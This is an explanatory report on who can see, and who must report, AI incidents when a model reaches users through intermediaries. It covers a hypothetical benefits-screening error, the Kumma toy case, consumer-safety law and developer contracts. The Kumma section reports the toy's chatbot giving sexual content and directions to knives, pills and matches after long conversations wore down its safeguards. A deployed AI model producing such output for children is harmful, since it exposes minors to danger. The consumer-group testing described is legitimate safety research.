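# Who must report AI incidents and usage when a model reaches users through other companies

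## The companies between a model and its user, and what each can see

AI incident reporting means telling an authority, another company or the public that an AI system caused harm or nearly did. Usage reporting means a company reporting, usually in totals, who uses its model, for what and how often. Both are fairly straightforward when one company trains a model and offers it to people under its own name, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. They get harder when the model reaches people through other firms. A hospital or a city office may buy a product from a small software company, which rents the model from a cloud company, which in turn has an agreement with the company that trained it. If the product fails, the company that trained the model may be the last to hear about it, even though its staff understand the model best.

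### Who is in the chain

The developer is the company that trains the underlying model. The European Union's AI Act calls it the provider of a general-purpose AI model. Other companies usually reach the model through an API, which lets their software send requests to the model and receive answers. The developer may run the API itself, or it may let a cloud host, such as Amazon or Microsoft, run the model on the host's servers and sell access there. A reseller sells access to models that it neither made nor runs. Routing services, which pass each request to one of many models, are resellers. A fine-tuner changes a model by training it further, say on a city's past decisions. An app maker builds a product that sends requests to someone else's model. The deployer is the organisation that puts the finished product to use, and the end user is the person who types into it. Any company between the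 developer and the end user is an intermediary.

The labels describe activities, so one firm can hold several. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) gives the example of a large technology company that trains a model, builds it into a product and uses the product itself. With openly released models, each layer may belong to a different organisation.

How much each firm knows depends on the arrangement. In *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains*, Brown (2023) describes seven arrangements, taken from researchers at the Centre for European Policy Studies. Where the customer can only send queries through an API, the developer keeps much of the control over how the customer uses the model, but the customer may lack the expertise to correct the model's errors. Where the developer hands over the model for the customer to retrain, the developer knows much less about what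 happens next. None of the seven puts a separate cloud company between the developer and the app maker. Such a company can run a model without showing its developer any of the traffic.

### One request, step by step

In an invented case, a small software firm builds an app that screens applications for public benefits and sells it to a city. The app uses a large developer's model, which the firm rents from a cloud host. A resident who qualifies for help with her rent applies on the city's website. The form asks for her total income over the past three months, and in one of those months her employer paid her a lump sum of back wages. The model treats the lump sum as regular pay, and the app marks her ineligible. A clerk with a long queue accepts the result, and the city turns her away.

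Anthropic makes the Claude models, and its API reference page, *Create a Message*, is a good guide to what such a request contains. In the benefits case, the sequence would be roughly as follows.

1. The resident enters her income, rent and household on the city's website. The entries go to the app maker's server, together with whatever her login reveals about her.
2. The server assembles a request. It names the model, sets a limit on the length of the answer and adds the system prompt, meaning the app maker's standing instructions (here, the city's eligibility rules). Then comes the resident's own text. The app maker may also add an identifier for the user.
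3. The server sends all this to the cloud host with an account key, a secret code that tells the host which customer is calling.
4. The host checks the key, runs the model and sends back the output, a few sentences ending in "not eligible".
5. The app shows the result to the clerk.
6. The clerk refuses the application, and the city posts a letter.

The host takes part only in steps 3 and 4. Anyone who could read the request would learn from its instructions that the app screens benefit claims, and from its text what this resident earns. The text might also include her name, if the app maker failed to remove it. But the request format has no field for who she is, what the city does with the answer, or what happens to her afterwards, so the host never learns that the city refused her or that she fell behind on her rent. A later complaint would not be linked to the original exchange either.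 The API ordinarily treats each request as self-contained, so an app has to resend any earlier conversation that the model needs to consider.

The optional identifier lets the developer see a little more. Anthropic provides a field of up to 512 characters, asks customers to fill it with an opaque code instead of a name, email address or phone number, and may use the code to help detect abuse. *Safety best practices*, OpenAI's guide for companies that build on its API, recommends a similar code for products where individuals interact with a model, but does not require one. Without such codes, the developer sees only the customer's account, which thousands of people may be using. If OpenAI detects suspicious cybersecurity activity on some of its models and the customer has sent no per-user codes, it may suspend the customer's whole organisation. If the customer has sent codes, OpenAI can suspend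 just the user involved.

Codes can also reach a model's developer through an extra intermediary. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* says an app maker that uses Vercel's routing service can attach a code that lets developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta tell its end users apart. Anthropic also lets a platform register a profile for each party the platform serves. According to Anthropic's *Create User Profile*, that party can be an individual end user or a company to which the platform resells Claude. The profile can include a country and a scrambled email address, but Anthropic's *User Profiles* says the platform supplies these details and Anthropic does not verify them.

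All of these tools are better at detecting misuse than failure. When someone asks for help with malware, the text contains evidence of misuse, and a code lets the developer link forty such requests to one person. The resident did nothing wrong, and the output about her reads like a competent answer. A reviewer would need her payslips to see that it is mistaken.

### What each party sees

In the benefits case, the cloud host alone is enough to keep the developer from seeing the model's traffic. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, hosts other companies' models through a service called Bedrock. According to AWS's *Data retention*, it does not currently share customers' prompts or outputs with those companies, though for a few models it keeps this traffic for a time and may review it. AWS may also run automated checks for breaches of its own terms or the developer's, according to its *Amazon Bedrock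 abuse detection*. It holds the customer responsible for what end users type in and what the model generates.

The app maker is closer to the event but may have kept no record of it. On Bedrock, the app maker can tag a request with labels it chooses, such as a project name, but AWS records those tags in the request logs only if the app maker has turned logging on.

Leaving aside anything the parties choose to tell each other, the default view from each position is roughly this:

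| Party | Sees by default | Does not see |
|---|---|---|
| Developer, when a host such as Bedrock runs the model | No prompts or outputs | The resident, the refusal, the harm |
| Developer, when the app maker connects directly | The account, instructions, user text and output; a user code if the app maker sends one | Who the resident is, unless the text names her; the city's decision; the harm |
| Cloud host | The account; the request and output as they pass through its systems | Who the resident is, unless the text names her; the city's decision; the harm |
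| Reseller or routing service, if there is one | Its own customer's account and the requests it forwards | What the app maker's customers do with the answers |
| Fine-tuner, if there is one | Its training data and test results | Live requests, unless it also runs the model or the app |
| App maker | Its own instructions, the form entries, the output | The city's final decision, unless clerks record it in the app; the harm |
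| Deployer (the city) | The application, the app's result, its own decision, any appeal | How the model reached its answer; whether other cities have the same problem |
| End user (the resident) | Her own answers and the refusal letter | The instructions, the model's output, possibly that a model was involved at all |

The city and the app maker each have one of the two pieces of information that would expose the error. The city knows that it refused her, and will hear from her if she appeals. The app maker knows how the form and the instructions fit together, and could work out that a lump sum would cause a mistake. The developer could test whether its model makes the same mistake in other companies' benefits apps, but it has no reason to.

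### Incidents and near misses

Whether the refusal counts as an incident depends on the definition. A common starting point comes from the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, define an AI incident as an event, circumstance or series of events in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction leads, directly or indirectly, to any of these harms:

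- injury or other harm to people's health, mental health included;
- disruption of the running of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

The rent case fits. Perset and Aranda put financial harm under harm to property, and in some countries a wrongful refusal would breach the resident's legal rights as well. The word "indirectly" is important here, since a clerk made the decision and the app only advised. "Use" takes in misuse, whether deliberate or not. And "series of events" leaves room for small incidents that add up to a serious one, as they would if the same form had tripped up four hundred applicants. (Lawmakers in Europe and the United States have written their own definitions for legal duties, most of them narrower.)

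Suppose the clerk had opened the payslips, spotted the lump sum and approved the application. Nobody would have come to harm, so there would have been no incident under the OECD definition. Perset and Aranda use the term "AI hazard" for an event that could plausibly lead to an incident, and they count near misses as hazards. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) instead defines incidents as events that caused or could have caused harm, which would include this case.

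Whether anyone records the event matters more than what it is called. The fault is the same in both versions of the story, except that in one a clerk had time to look at some payslips. The next clerk may not have time, and a second city that buys the app may have no clerk checking at all. If the app maker counts only harms, its product will look safe as long as careful people keep correcting its mistakes. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) notes that mature high-risk fields include near-miss monitoring in their systems for detecting trouble, and that AI has no widely adopted equivalent.

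A wider duty to report can mean more work for the firms that write reports and the authorities that read them, as Sidhu and colleagues acknowledge. A clerk who corrects the app ten times a day is not going to file ten reports. Sidhu and colleagues also leave open whether a recurring failure is one incident or many. A single badly worded form could be one incident to the app maker and four hundred to the city. For near misses like these, a monthly tally from the city to the app maker would probably be enough. It would take little work, and a run of corrections about lump sums would stand out.

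### Who reports what to whom

That tally would still be a kind of incident report, because it counts things that went wrong or nearly did. A usage report describes activity in general. For example, a cloud host might publish the share of its traffic that comes from public services, which would help show where governments rely on AI. The resident's request would be counted in that traffic, but not identified as a mistake.

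Who receives the report also matters. If the city tells the app maker about the lump sum, the app maker can rewrite the form, perhaps within a day. That doesn't help people the city has already refused, who may hear of the problem only if someone makes it public. An authority can investigate and can compare reports from companies that have no contact with each other, so it might notice that two unrelated benefits apps share a fault in the same underlying model.

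However, a duty to report achieves nothing if the company that holds it cannot learn about the event. If a law required only that developers report every wrongful refusal of a benefit to which their models contributed, the developer in the rent case could comply without reporting anything, because it would not know of any such refusal.

Sidhu and colleagues find this problem across the whole field. Signs of an incident are scattered among cloud providers, downstream developers and application makers, and no single company can see them all. Some harms come to light only when the people affected report them. Sidhu and colleagues cite research by Yan and colleagues (2025) on production incidents in generative AI cloud services, in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the cases. That figure is for cloud service operations, so it does not apply directly to benefit decisions.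 Monitors would probably do worse there, since a wrong refusal triggers no error message.

The same paper surveys the safety frameworks that eleven AI companies have published. Only Microsoft's and NVIDIA's explicitly include some form of "downstream attribution." NVIDIA's version is a watermark, a hidden signal in the output that lets others detect that a model produced it. A watermark could confirm where the text on the clerk's screen came from, but neither NVIDIA nor anyone else could learn from it that a city had relied on the text to refuse someone help with her rent. The companies may do more than they publish.

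Even someone willing to report an incident would struggle to describe it fully alone. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) proposes a standard set of 29 criteria for describing an incident, seven of them mandatory. The criteria include the severity of the harm, the people affected, the sector, the training data, the type of model and the task it performed. In the rent case, the city could describe the harm and the app maker could describe the task, but questions about training data would have to go to the model's developer.

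Brown argues that organisations deploying AI need a way to report problems back up the supply chain to whichever supplier can best fix them. He cites a proposal from Stanford researchers that downstream users should publicly report a model's failures to its developer, much as people file software bugs, and that developers should notify downstream users when they change or withdraw a model. Notifying them all may be difficult, because a developer may not know who they all are.

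OpenAI's advice to app makers covers part of the route. OpenAI tells them to give users an easy way to report problems and to have a person monitor the reports. It also recommends that a person review outputs before anyone acts on them, especially when the stakes are high. Proper review would have saved the resident's application. The reporting channel is less certain to help, because she dealt only with the city and may never have heard of the app maker. Even if her complaint reached the app maker, it would still be two companies away from the developer.

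When nobody passes an incident on, the remaining way to learn of it is through the press. The OECD runs a public monitor of AI incidents that starts from media reports. The OECD's *AI Incidents* explains that it does so because many other incidents never become public, and that those covered in media and academic publications are likely a small subset. One resident's refused rent application would be unlikely to appear among them.

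## The Kumma teddy bear: a toy maker using OpenAI's model

Kumma is a talking teddy bear that the toy company FoloToy ships from China and sells for $99. Its conversations reached the press in November 2025 because a consumer group, the US PIRG Education Fund (PIRG), had bought one and talked to it at length. PIRG is a non-profit that has reported on dangerous toys every year for four decades. The chain was short, with OpenAI as the developer, FoloToy as the app maker and families as the buyers, but the alarm still came from outside both companies.

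### What PIRG found

For *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025) bought four toys with AI chatbots inside. One could not hold an internet connection, so they tested the Kumma teddy bear, a small robot called Miko 3, and a stuffed rocket called Grok (no relation to xAI's model). They asked the toys about dangerous household objects, sex, drugs and violence, first in short exchanges and then in conversations lasting from ten minutes to an hour.

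All three toys mostly dodged the mature topics in short exchanges, but Kumma's safeguards broke down in long ones. Once a researcher raised a sexual topic, the bear's answers became more explicit and introduced new topics, including role-play between teachers and students. Kumma also named likely places to find knives, pills, matches and plastic bags, sometimes while advising the child to ask an adult. Murray and colleagues concede that a child is unlikely to ask what their researchers asked. The answers also varied between attempts, so the published conversations are only a sample.

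Kumma ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o by default, but its owner could pick another model through FoloToy's web interface. The bear was running GPT-4o when it had sexual conversations and gave directions to knives and pills. It gave detailed instructions for lighting a match while running Mistral Large, a model from the French company Mistral. Press accounts tend not to distinguish between the two models. Landymore's *OpenAI Blocks Toymaker After Its AI Teddy Bear Is Caught Telling Children* describes GPT-4o as the model behind the toy and then lists the match instructions as its first major failing.

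### Suspension and return to sale

PIRG released its findings on 13 November. OpenAI suspended FoloToy a day later, according to aggregoctt's *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*, a repost of an Ars Technica article. In its statement to PIRG, OpenAI said only that it had suspended the developer for violating its policies. FoloToy had at first promised to withdraw only Kumma. It then halted sales of all its products and announced a safety audit of the whole range, as Landymore reports.

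By December Kumma was back on sale, and PIRG found that it no longer explained how to light matches or discussed kinks. The fix seems to have lasted. When PIRG tested seven toys for its November 2026 report, Kumma cut off inappropriate conversations even when they ran long, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026). Another toy, the Alilo Smart AI Bunny, gave sexually explicit answers for the second year in a row, although Alilo had said in December 2025 that it was conducting a rigorous review.

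It is unclear which model the repaired bear uses. In early 2026 FoloToy was still advertising access to OpenAI's GPT-5.1, while OpenAI told PIRG that FoloToy's access remained revoked. In *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them*, Landymore considers three explanations: the advertising is false, FoloToy opened a new account under another name, or it is running one of OpenAI's open-weight models, which require no account. FoloToy could also have bought access through a reseller. Nobody outside the two companies can tell which explanation is right, so outsiders can't check whether the suspension worked.

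### Who could have known earlier

FoloToy had the best chance to catch the problems before the bear went on sale. It chose the default model and offered the alternatives, and an employee could have tested the bear by talking to it for an hour. R.J. Cross, who co-wrote the PIRG report, says in Fairplay's *100 experts and organizations urge transparency from AI toy companies* that toy companies could easily have spotted many of the problems by looking for them more diligently.

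OpenAI told PIRG that it monitors activity on its services for policy violations and offers companies some tools for detecting harmful content. In August 2025, three months before the Kumma findings, OpenAI had said publicly that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. Kumma failed in this way. OpenAI suspended FoloToy only after PIRG published its findings.

OpenAI could probably see the bear's conversations, though this is an inference. The suspension implies that FoloToy had an account with OpenAI, and since apps resend earlier conversation, a single request from late in one of PIRG's sessions could have contained most of the escalation. The published accounts do not show what OpenAI's monitoring flagged, whether a person read any of it, or whether OpenAI knew that this customer made toys, so they do not establish that OpenAI overlooked the conversations.

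OpenAI's classifiers, the automated filters that look for prohibited content, may also have flagged little. Kumma's explanation of kink emphasised trust and consent, and an adult who asked an ordinary chatbot the same questions might get a similar answer without anyone objecting. The answer was a problem because it came from a teddy bear. To recognise the violation, OpenAI would have needed to know what kind of product was sending the requests, perhaps from FoloToy's standing instructions to the model, if those mentioned a toy or a child.

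Monitoring at OpenAI would not have found the match instructions, because GPT-4o did not produce them. Mistral, or whichever company was running Mistral's model, was better placed to see them. When an app maker lets customers switch between models, each supplier sees only part of the product's behaviour, so only FoloToy was in a position to see all of it.

### Signing up as a toy company

A developer could learn that a customer makes toys by asking. Early in 2026 PIRG tested whether five developers asked, by applying for developer access as "PIRG AI Toy Inc." (Gadget Review's *20+ "Kids" Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT* reports the name). Four asked no substantive questions about the applicant's plans and asked for little more than an email address and a credit card. The fifth, Anthropic, asked how PIRG intended to use its models and whether the product was for minors.

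PIRG then used three of the platforms to build chatbots that imitated an AI teddy bear. Each took less than 15 minutes. NBC News Clone's *Many AI toys claim to use chatbots meant for adults and teens*, a rewrite of an NBC News report, names the three platforms and includes the companies' replies.

| Company | Asked about intended use? | Imitation toy built? | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No | Yes | Its policies protecting minors bind every developer; it takes enforcement action and runs classifiers |
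| Google | No | Yes | None |
| Meta | No | None reported | None reported |
| xAI | No | None reported | None |
| Anthropic | Yes, including whether the product was for minors | Yes | Its own users must be over 18; developers must use age-appropriate guardrails and tell users that the product runs on AI |

Anthropic's question did not prevent PIRG from building the imitation toy. NBC also found that organisations signing up with Anthropic must agree to extra guidelines on products for under-18s, but developers who register as individuals never see them, according to NBC News Clone.

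PIRG tested only the first few minutes of a customer's relationship with a developer. It did not put its imitation toys on the market, so the results show little about what later monitoring would have caught. A toy maker could also lie on the form, but the answers would be useful even if the developer turned nobody away. Cross told Landymore that if she ran an AI company, she would want a list of everyone who had said they wanted to make a product for children. OpenAI could use such a list to apply stricter filters to those accounts, and after the Kumma findings it could have warned every toy maker on it to test long conversations.

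PIRG had to compile its own list from advertisements. It found more than 20 toys whose sellers claimed to use OpenAI's models, and five whose sellers claimed to use Google's, although Google's terms bar products aimed at under-18s. The count is uncertain because some sellers misspelled the names of OpenAI's products or claimed to use both companies' systems. A usage report from each developer, giving the number of customers who make children's products, would be better evidence, but developers that don't ask customers whether they make such products would struggle to produce one.

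### Who owed a report

Developers' usage policies tell app makers to protect minors, but those are private terms. The main federal reporting duty for toys is section 15(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act, which binds manufacturers, importers, distributors and retailers. Any of them must inform the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) immediately if it obtains information that reasonably supports one of these conclusions about a product:

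- it fails to meet a safety rule, standard or ban that the CPSC enforces, or a voluntary standard that the CPSC has relied on;
- it contains a defect that could create a substantial hazard;
- it creates an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death.

The CPSC's regulations define "immediately" as within 24 hours, though a company that is unsure whether it must report can normally take up to ten working days to investigate. They treat a company as knowing whatever it would have learned by looking into complaints with due care. A company does not have to report if it knows that the CPSC already has adequate information. The duty can apply even if no one has been hurt.

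Whether a toy's speech can trigger it is less certain. The federal toy standard deals with physical hazards such as small parts, magnets and batteries, so only the other two grounds could apply. The match instructions are the strongest candidate, because a young child who followed them could be badly burned, and a design that lets a toy recite them to a child looks like a defect. FoloToy could answer that the bear also said matches were for grown-ups, and that the child would have to find the matches and strike one. The directions to knives make a weaker case, since most children already know that knives are kept in a kitchen drawer.

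Section 15(b) is least likely to cover the sexual conversations, which caused the most outrage of all PIRG's findings. The Act addresses risks of death, physical injury and serious or frequent illness, while the likely harm to a child from hearing about bondage is psychological.

If the duty did apply, it applied to FoloToy. Murray and colleagues list FoloToy's own website as the place to buy Kumma. A toy sold that way may have no American importer or shop to share the duty, so the CPSC would have to pursue a manufacturer abroad. FoloToy may have filed a report, but the public would not ordinarily find out, because Section 6(b) of the same Act generally keeps such reports confidential.

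OpenAI's duty to report depends on whether its model counts as part of the bear. The Act defines a consumer product as an article, or a component part of one, produced or distributed for consumers to use at home, at school or in recreation. One reason to call the model a component is that the bear cannot hold a conversation without one. But OpenAI sold a general-purpose service to a business and shipped nothing to the family, and the bear's owner could choose a different model from a menu. The rule probably does not cover OpenAI. If it doesn't, OpenAI was free to suspend its customer after PIRG's findings without telling the CPSC, other toy makers or the families who owned the bear.

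Federal authorities have instead had to ask for information. In a one-off inquiry in September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, ordered OpenAI and six other companies to report how their chatbots may affect children and teenagers. Senator Blackburn's office released a letter giving toy makers until 6 January 2026 to describe their safeguards. In March Senator Duckworth's office (2026) published a letter urging the FTC to investigate the toy companies themselves.

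Section 15(b) names retailers, which puts shops in a different position from OpenAI. On 23 November 2026 more than 155 child safety groups and experts asked Amazon and eBay to stop selling chatbot toys for under-16s until independent tests show them to be safe. According to Daily Voice, neither company committed to doing so in its initial response. Two days later Toy News Online's *Cute Companions or Hidden Hazards?* (2026), a blog post, said that Amazon, Walmart and Macy's had moved to pull two of the toys PIRG tested. A retailer that pulled one of those toys would still have to report it to the CPSC if it concluded that the toy posed a serious risk of injury.

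### California's ban on chatbot toys

In 2026 California passed a law aimed directly at these products, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 867* (2026). The governor signed it on 10 September. From 1 January 2027 until 2031, it is due to ban the making and selling of toys that include a companion chatbot, meaning one that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over repeated interactions. An earlier draft covered toys for under-18s, according to The Toy Association's *AI Companion Chatbot Legislation Update*, but the final law covers products designed, marketed or manufactured for play by children under 16. Sellers should find it hard to escape the ban by changing an age label, though some might try. The coalition that wrote to Amazon found many listings that promoted a toy for three-year-olds while showing an age setting of 16 to 18.

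The definition of a companion chatbot may be more open to dispute. Murray and colleagues found that Miko 3 usually seemed to remember nothing from one prompt to the next. Its maker might argue that a toy with so little memory cannot sustain a relationship.

SB 867 does not require FoloToy, shops or the model's developer to report incidents, such as a bear explaining how to light a match. It also does not require anyone to recall toys that families already own. The law appears not to cover the model's developer, since selling API access to a toy company is not selling a toy.

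## What the standard contracts require each company to report

OpenAI said it suspended FoloToy for violating its policies, which are part of the terms that its business customers accept. Anyone who builds a product on a commercial model accepts similar terms. Where no law applies, these terms contain the only rules on what an app maker and a developer must report to each other. OpenAI and Anthropic both require customers to report a hacked account, and OpenAI promises to tell customers about leaks of their users' personal data. Neither developer's standard terms require an app maker to report that its product has harmed someone.

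### The documents and their dates

Each developer divides its terms among several documents and updates them separately. An app maker that connects to OpenAI directly accepts these:

- The Services Agreement is the main contract. The clauses discussed below come from the version that OpenAI brought into force on 31 May 2025, a date recorded in a forum post, *New OpenAI Services Agreement* (2025). The current version bears the date 1 January 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms*, a page from a service that tracks companies' terms.
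- OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) set out what customers and their users may not do. The latest version took effect on 20 November 2026.
- OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) add rules for particular products. OpenAI updated them on 13 November 2026.
- A data processing addendum, which OpenAI (2025) brought into force on 1 January 2026, covers personal data.

The clause about hacked accounts has the same wording in the edition for US federal agencies, which OpenAI agreed to in April 2026, so the January revision probably did not change it.

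Anthropic has a similar set:

- Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* are the main contract. They still carried the date 17 June 2025 in late October 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Commercial Terms*. The clauses below come from an edition for US federal agencies, which has its own provisions on matters such as fees and disputes.
- Anthropic's *Usage Policy* sets out banned and high-risk uses. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy* dates the current version to 12 November 2026.
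- Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* deal with fine-tuning, cloud platforms and certain models.

On the points that matter for reporting, the two sets compare as follows.

| Subject | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for end users | The customer must not let end users break the policies, and answers for what they do | The policy addresses end users directly; the customer and its users must both comply |
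| Monitoring by the developer | Yes | Yes, but by default Anthropic cannot see content on Amazon's or Google's cloud |
| Help with investigations | No general duty | The customer must answer reasonable questions about its identity and its use of the model |
| Leak of personal data | OpenAI must tell the customer without undue delay | A separate data processing addendum applies |
| Hacked account | The customer must tell OpenAI promptly | The customer must tell Anthropic promptly, and must also report denial-of-service attacks |
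| Harm to end users | No duty to report | A request to report harmful outputs, but no duty |
| Codes that tell users apart | Recommended | Optional |
| Resale | A service that gives others direct access to the models needs prior approval | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Audit | The customer may check OpenAI's data protection once a year; OpenAI has no matching right | Anthropic's right to ask questions is the nearest equivalent |

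### Rules passed down the chain

A contract binds only those who agree to it, and the resident who applied for help with her rent has no agreement with the developer. OpenAI therefore makes its customers promise not to let end users break the rules. Anthropic says its policy applies to everyone who submits inputs, including people who use products built on Claude, but in practice it also has to rely on the app maker. In May 2024 Anthropic asked customers only for "reasonable efforts" to make their end users comply, but its later terms drop that qualification.

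The city is in the same position as the resident. A developer's rule that a person must review each refusal binds the city only if the app maker includes it in its own contract with the city. Outsiders cannot enforce the developer's rules either. Some legal systems let a person enforce a promise that two other parties made for her benefit, but OpenAI's agreement expressly excludes this. If the app maker ignored the rule on human review, the resident could not sue it for breaking its promise to OpenAI, though she might have other claims.

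An app maker that uses a model through a cloud host may still have a contract with the model's developer. For example, a company that uses Claude on Amazon Bedrock also accepts terms with Anthropic. Anthropic can therefore have a contractual right to ask the benefits app's maker what it is doing, even though by default, except with certain models, it sees none of the app's prompts or outputs. In its March 2024 terms for Google's cloud, Anthropic (2024) said it received data such as the volume of each customer's usage, partly to monitor compliance. Anthropic might notice from usage volume that a stolen account is suddenly running day and night, but it could not tell from volume that an app treats back wages as regular pay.

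OpenAI knew more about its customers' products before November 2022, when it still required app makers to register their applications. It then dropped the requirement and said it would rely on automated and manual monitoring instead, according to the change log in its usage policies. If OpenAI had kept the register, it might have something close to the list of toy makers that R.J. Cross of PIRG wanted. In November 2026 it brought back prior approval, but only for services that let third parties use its models directly. A routing service would presumably need approval, but the benefits app would not, because OpenAI exempts products that only use a model to power their own features.

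OpenAI's service terms require customers to follow its API documentation, but OpenAI only recommends the codes for end users, so customers don't have to send them. The main agreement lets OpenAI ask a customer to suspend an individual's account, which works for an employee whose company manages her ChatGPT login. The resident has no such account. If OpenAI flagged her requests and the app maker had sent no code for her, OpenAI would have to ask the app maker to deal with her or act against the app maker itself.

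### Why data breaches have a reporting rule

OpenAI's promise to report data breaches follows European law. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a controller decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. Article 33 requires a processor that becomes aware of a personal data breach to notify the controller without undue delay. The controller must then notify the data-protection authority, within 72 hours where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. The GDPR also requires controllers and processors to have a contract, which is why developers publish data processing addenda. OpenAI's addendum repeats the processor's duty almost word for word and does not limit it to customers in Europe.

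Suppose that the city is in the EU and that the app maker connects directly to OpenAI. The city would normally be the controller and the app maker its processor. OpenAI would be a sub-processor, a role its addendum provides for. If a hacker copied the resident's application from OpenAI's servers, the notices would go like this:

1. OpenAI tells the app maker.
2. The app maker tells the city.
3. The city tells the data-protection authority and, if the risk to her is high, the resident.

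The wrongful refusal would set off none of these steps. OpenAI's addendum defines a personal data breach as a breach of security that leads to the loss, alteration or exposure of data. When the model misread the lump sum, every piece of data stayed where it belonged. (The resident may have other rights under the GDPR, but they don't make the app maker report the error to OpenAI.)

The technical supplier is often the first to learn of a data breach, so the law requires it to notify the organisation that deals with the public. With the benefits app, however, the city finds out first, when somebody appeals. A useful notice would have to go from the city to the app maker and then to the developer, which Article 33 does not require.

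### Harm to users

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI requires app makers to report faulty outputs or misuse, though both invite reports. Anthropic's policy asks anyone who believes an output is inaccurate, biased or harmful to notify the company by email or through a button in its products. OpenAI says it offers a simple way to report misuse.

OpenAI's main contract, the *Business terms* (2023), required customers to report unauthorised use of the service as well as unauthorised access to it, but by 2025 the clause covered access alone. "Unauthorised use" arguably included cases where an app maker caught a user writing malware, though the phrase more naturally refers to an intruder. Companies whose apps run inside ChatGPT have a further security duty under OpenAI's *Plugin terms*, which require them to report vulnerabilities and breaches promptly.

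The hypothesis that developers must report data breaches while customers need not report harm therefore holds for these terms. But customers do have to report some things to developers, and the clearest example apart from hacked accounts is intellectual property claims. Both developers offer customers protection against certain claims that the model or its outputs infringe someone's rights, but only if the customer promptly notifies them of the claim. If a photographer sues the app maker over an image the model produced, the developer will probably hear about it within days.

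If the resident sues the app maker over her rent, no such protection applies, and the app maker has no contractual reason to tell the developer. If she sued OpenAI over the benefits app, OpenAI's ordinary agreement would require the app maker to cover OpenAI's costs.

Neither developer explains why it doesn't require reports of harm, but some commercial reasons are easy to guess. OpenAI makes its customers solely responsible for checking whether outputs are accurate and suitable. If it also collected reports of harm, it would have to pay people to read them, and a court might later ask why it had not acted on one. Business customers send trade secrets and personal records through these models and generally want the developer to know less about their work. A start-up choosing between two similar models may prefer the one with less paperwork. But developers also need to hear about failures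 in order to fix them. Asking for reports without requiring them gets developers some of this information without putting customers off, though firms are unlikely to volunteer embarrassing failures.

### When confidentiality gets in the way

An app maker that wants to report a failure can show its prompts and outputs to anyone, subject to privacy law and its other contracts, because both developers treat them as the customer's confidential information. It has less freedom to share what the developer tells it. If an OpenAI engineer explained in confidence why the model misreads lump sums, the app maker could share the explanation with its own staff and contractors, but not with the city.

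OpenAI's agreement also forbids either side from making public statements about their relationship without written permission. An app maker that announced "our benefits app, which runs on OpenAI's model, wrongly refused four hundred people" might break this clause by naming its supplier. It could leave the name out, but then other companies that use the same model would not know to check their own products. A private report to a regulator would not be a public statement.

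The limits on the developer are tighter. If OpenAI's staff noticed the same mistake in two unrelated benefits apps, they could not show one customer's prompts to the other customer or to the city. They might be able to give a general warning that named nobody, but OpenAI also promises to use customers' content only to provide the service, comply with the law, enforce its policies and prevent abuse.

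An exception applies after OpenAI suspends or terminates a customer's access. OpenAI may then share information about content that broke its rules, if this is reasonably necessary to protect someone from harm. If FoloToy had accepted these terms, OpenAI could have warned other companies about Kumma, but would not have been obliged to. The exception would not cover the lump-sum error, because a wrong answer is not in itself a violation.

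Both developers' contracts allow a company to disclose confidential information when the law requires it. A legal duty to report is therefore more useful than a voluntary scheme. If a statute required OpenAI to report the benefits error, OpenAI could do so without breaching confidentiality. The exception would not cover a voluntary report to an industry body.

OpenAI's usage policies could also discourage outsiders from looking for failures, because they ban "unsolicited safety testing". Read literally, this might cover a consumer group that opens an account and builds an imitation toy to see what the model will tell a child. The same policies allow model evaluation and benchmarking, so the boundary is unclear. Anthropic has a narrower ban on deliberately bypassing its safeguards without permission. Someone who tested a benefits app by asking about ordinary payslips would not violate that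 ban.

### Why developers reach for suspension

When a customer breaks the rules, the developer could claim damages, end the contract or suspend access. Suspension is by far the easiest. OpenAI's standard agreement lets it suspend a customer that violates its policies, without warning if necessary. To terminate for a serious breach, it must first give the customer thirty days to fix the problem. Most claims for damages must go to arbitration, normally after up to sixty days of informal talks. The award usually can't exceed what the customer paid OpenAI in the previous year, which for a small app maker may be less than the legal fees.

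Suspension suits an account that is sending out malware, but not a benefits app that makes unintentional errors. Switching off the app would prevent further errors, but it would not reopen past refusals, and it would delay applicants whom the app would have assessed correctly. OpenAI would also not have to tell the city why the app had stopped working.

The threat of suspension may discourage reporting too. An app maker that admits its product broke a usage rule gives the developer a reason to suspend it, and neither developer's usage policy promises leniency to customers who report their own violations. The app maker might reasonably decide to fix the problem without reporting it.

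Large buyers can negotiate different terms. In the version of its agreement for US federal agencies, OpenAI gave up the right to suspend a customer simply for violating its policies. It can still suspend one when the law requires it or in what it calls a security emergency, which its ordinary agreement defines broadly enough to include a credible risk of harm. A buyer with that much bargaining power could presumably also ask for a promise to report known failures.

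### The benefits app under these terms

Both developers have rules for decisions like the one about the resident's rent. OpenAI bars customers from automating high-stakes actions without human review in sensitive areas, which include essential government services. Because a clerk accepted the refusal, the app maker could say it had complied.

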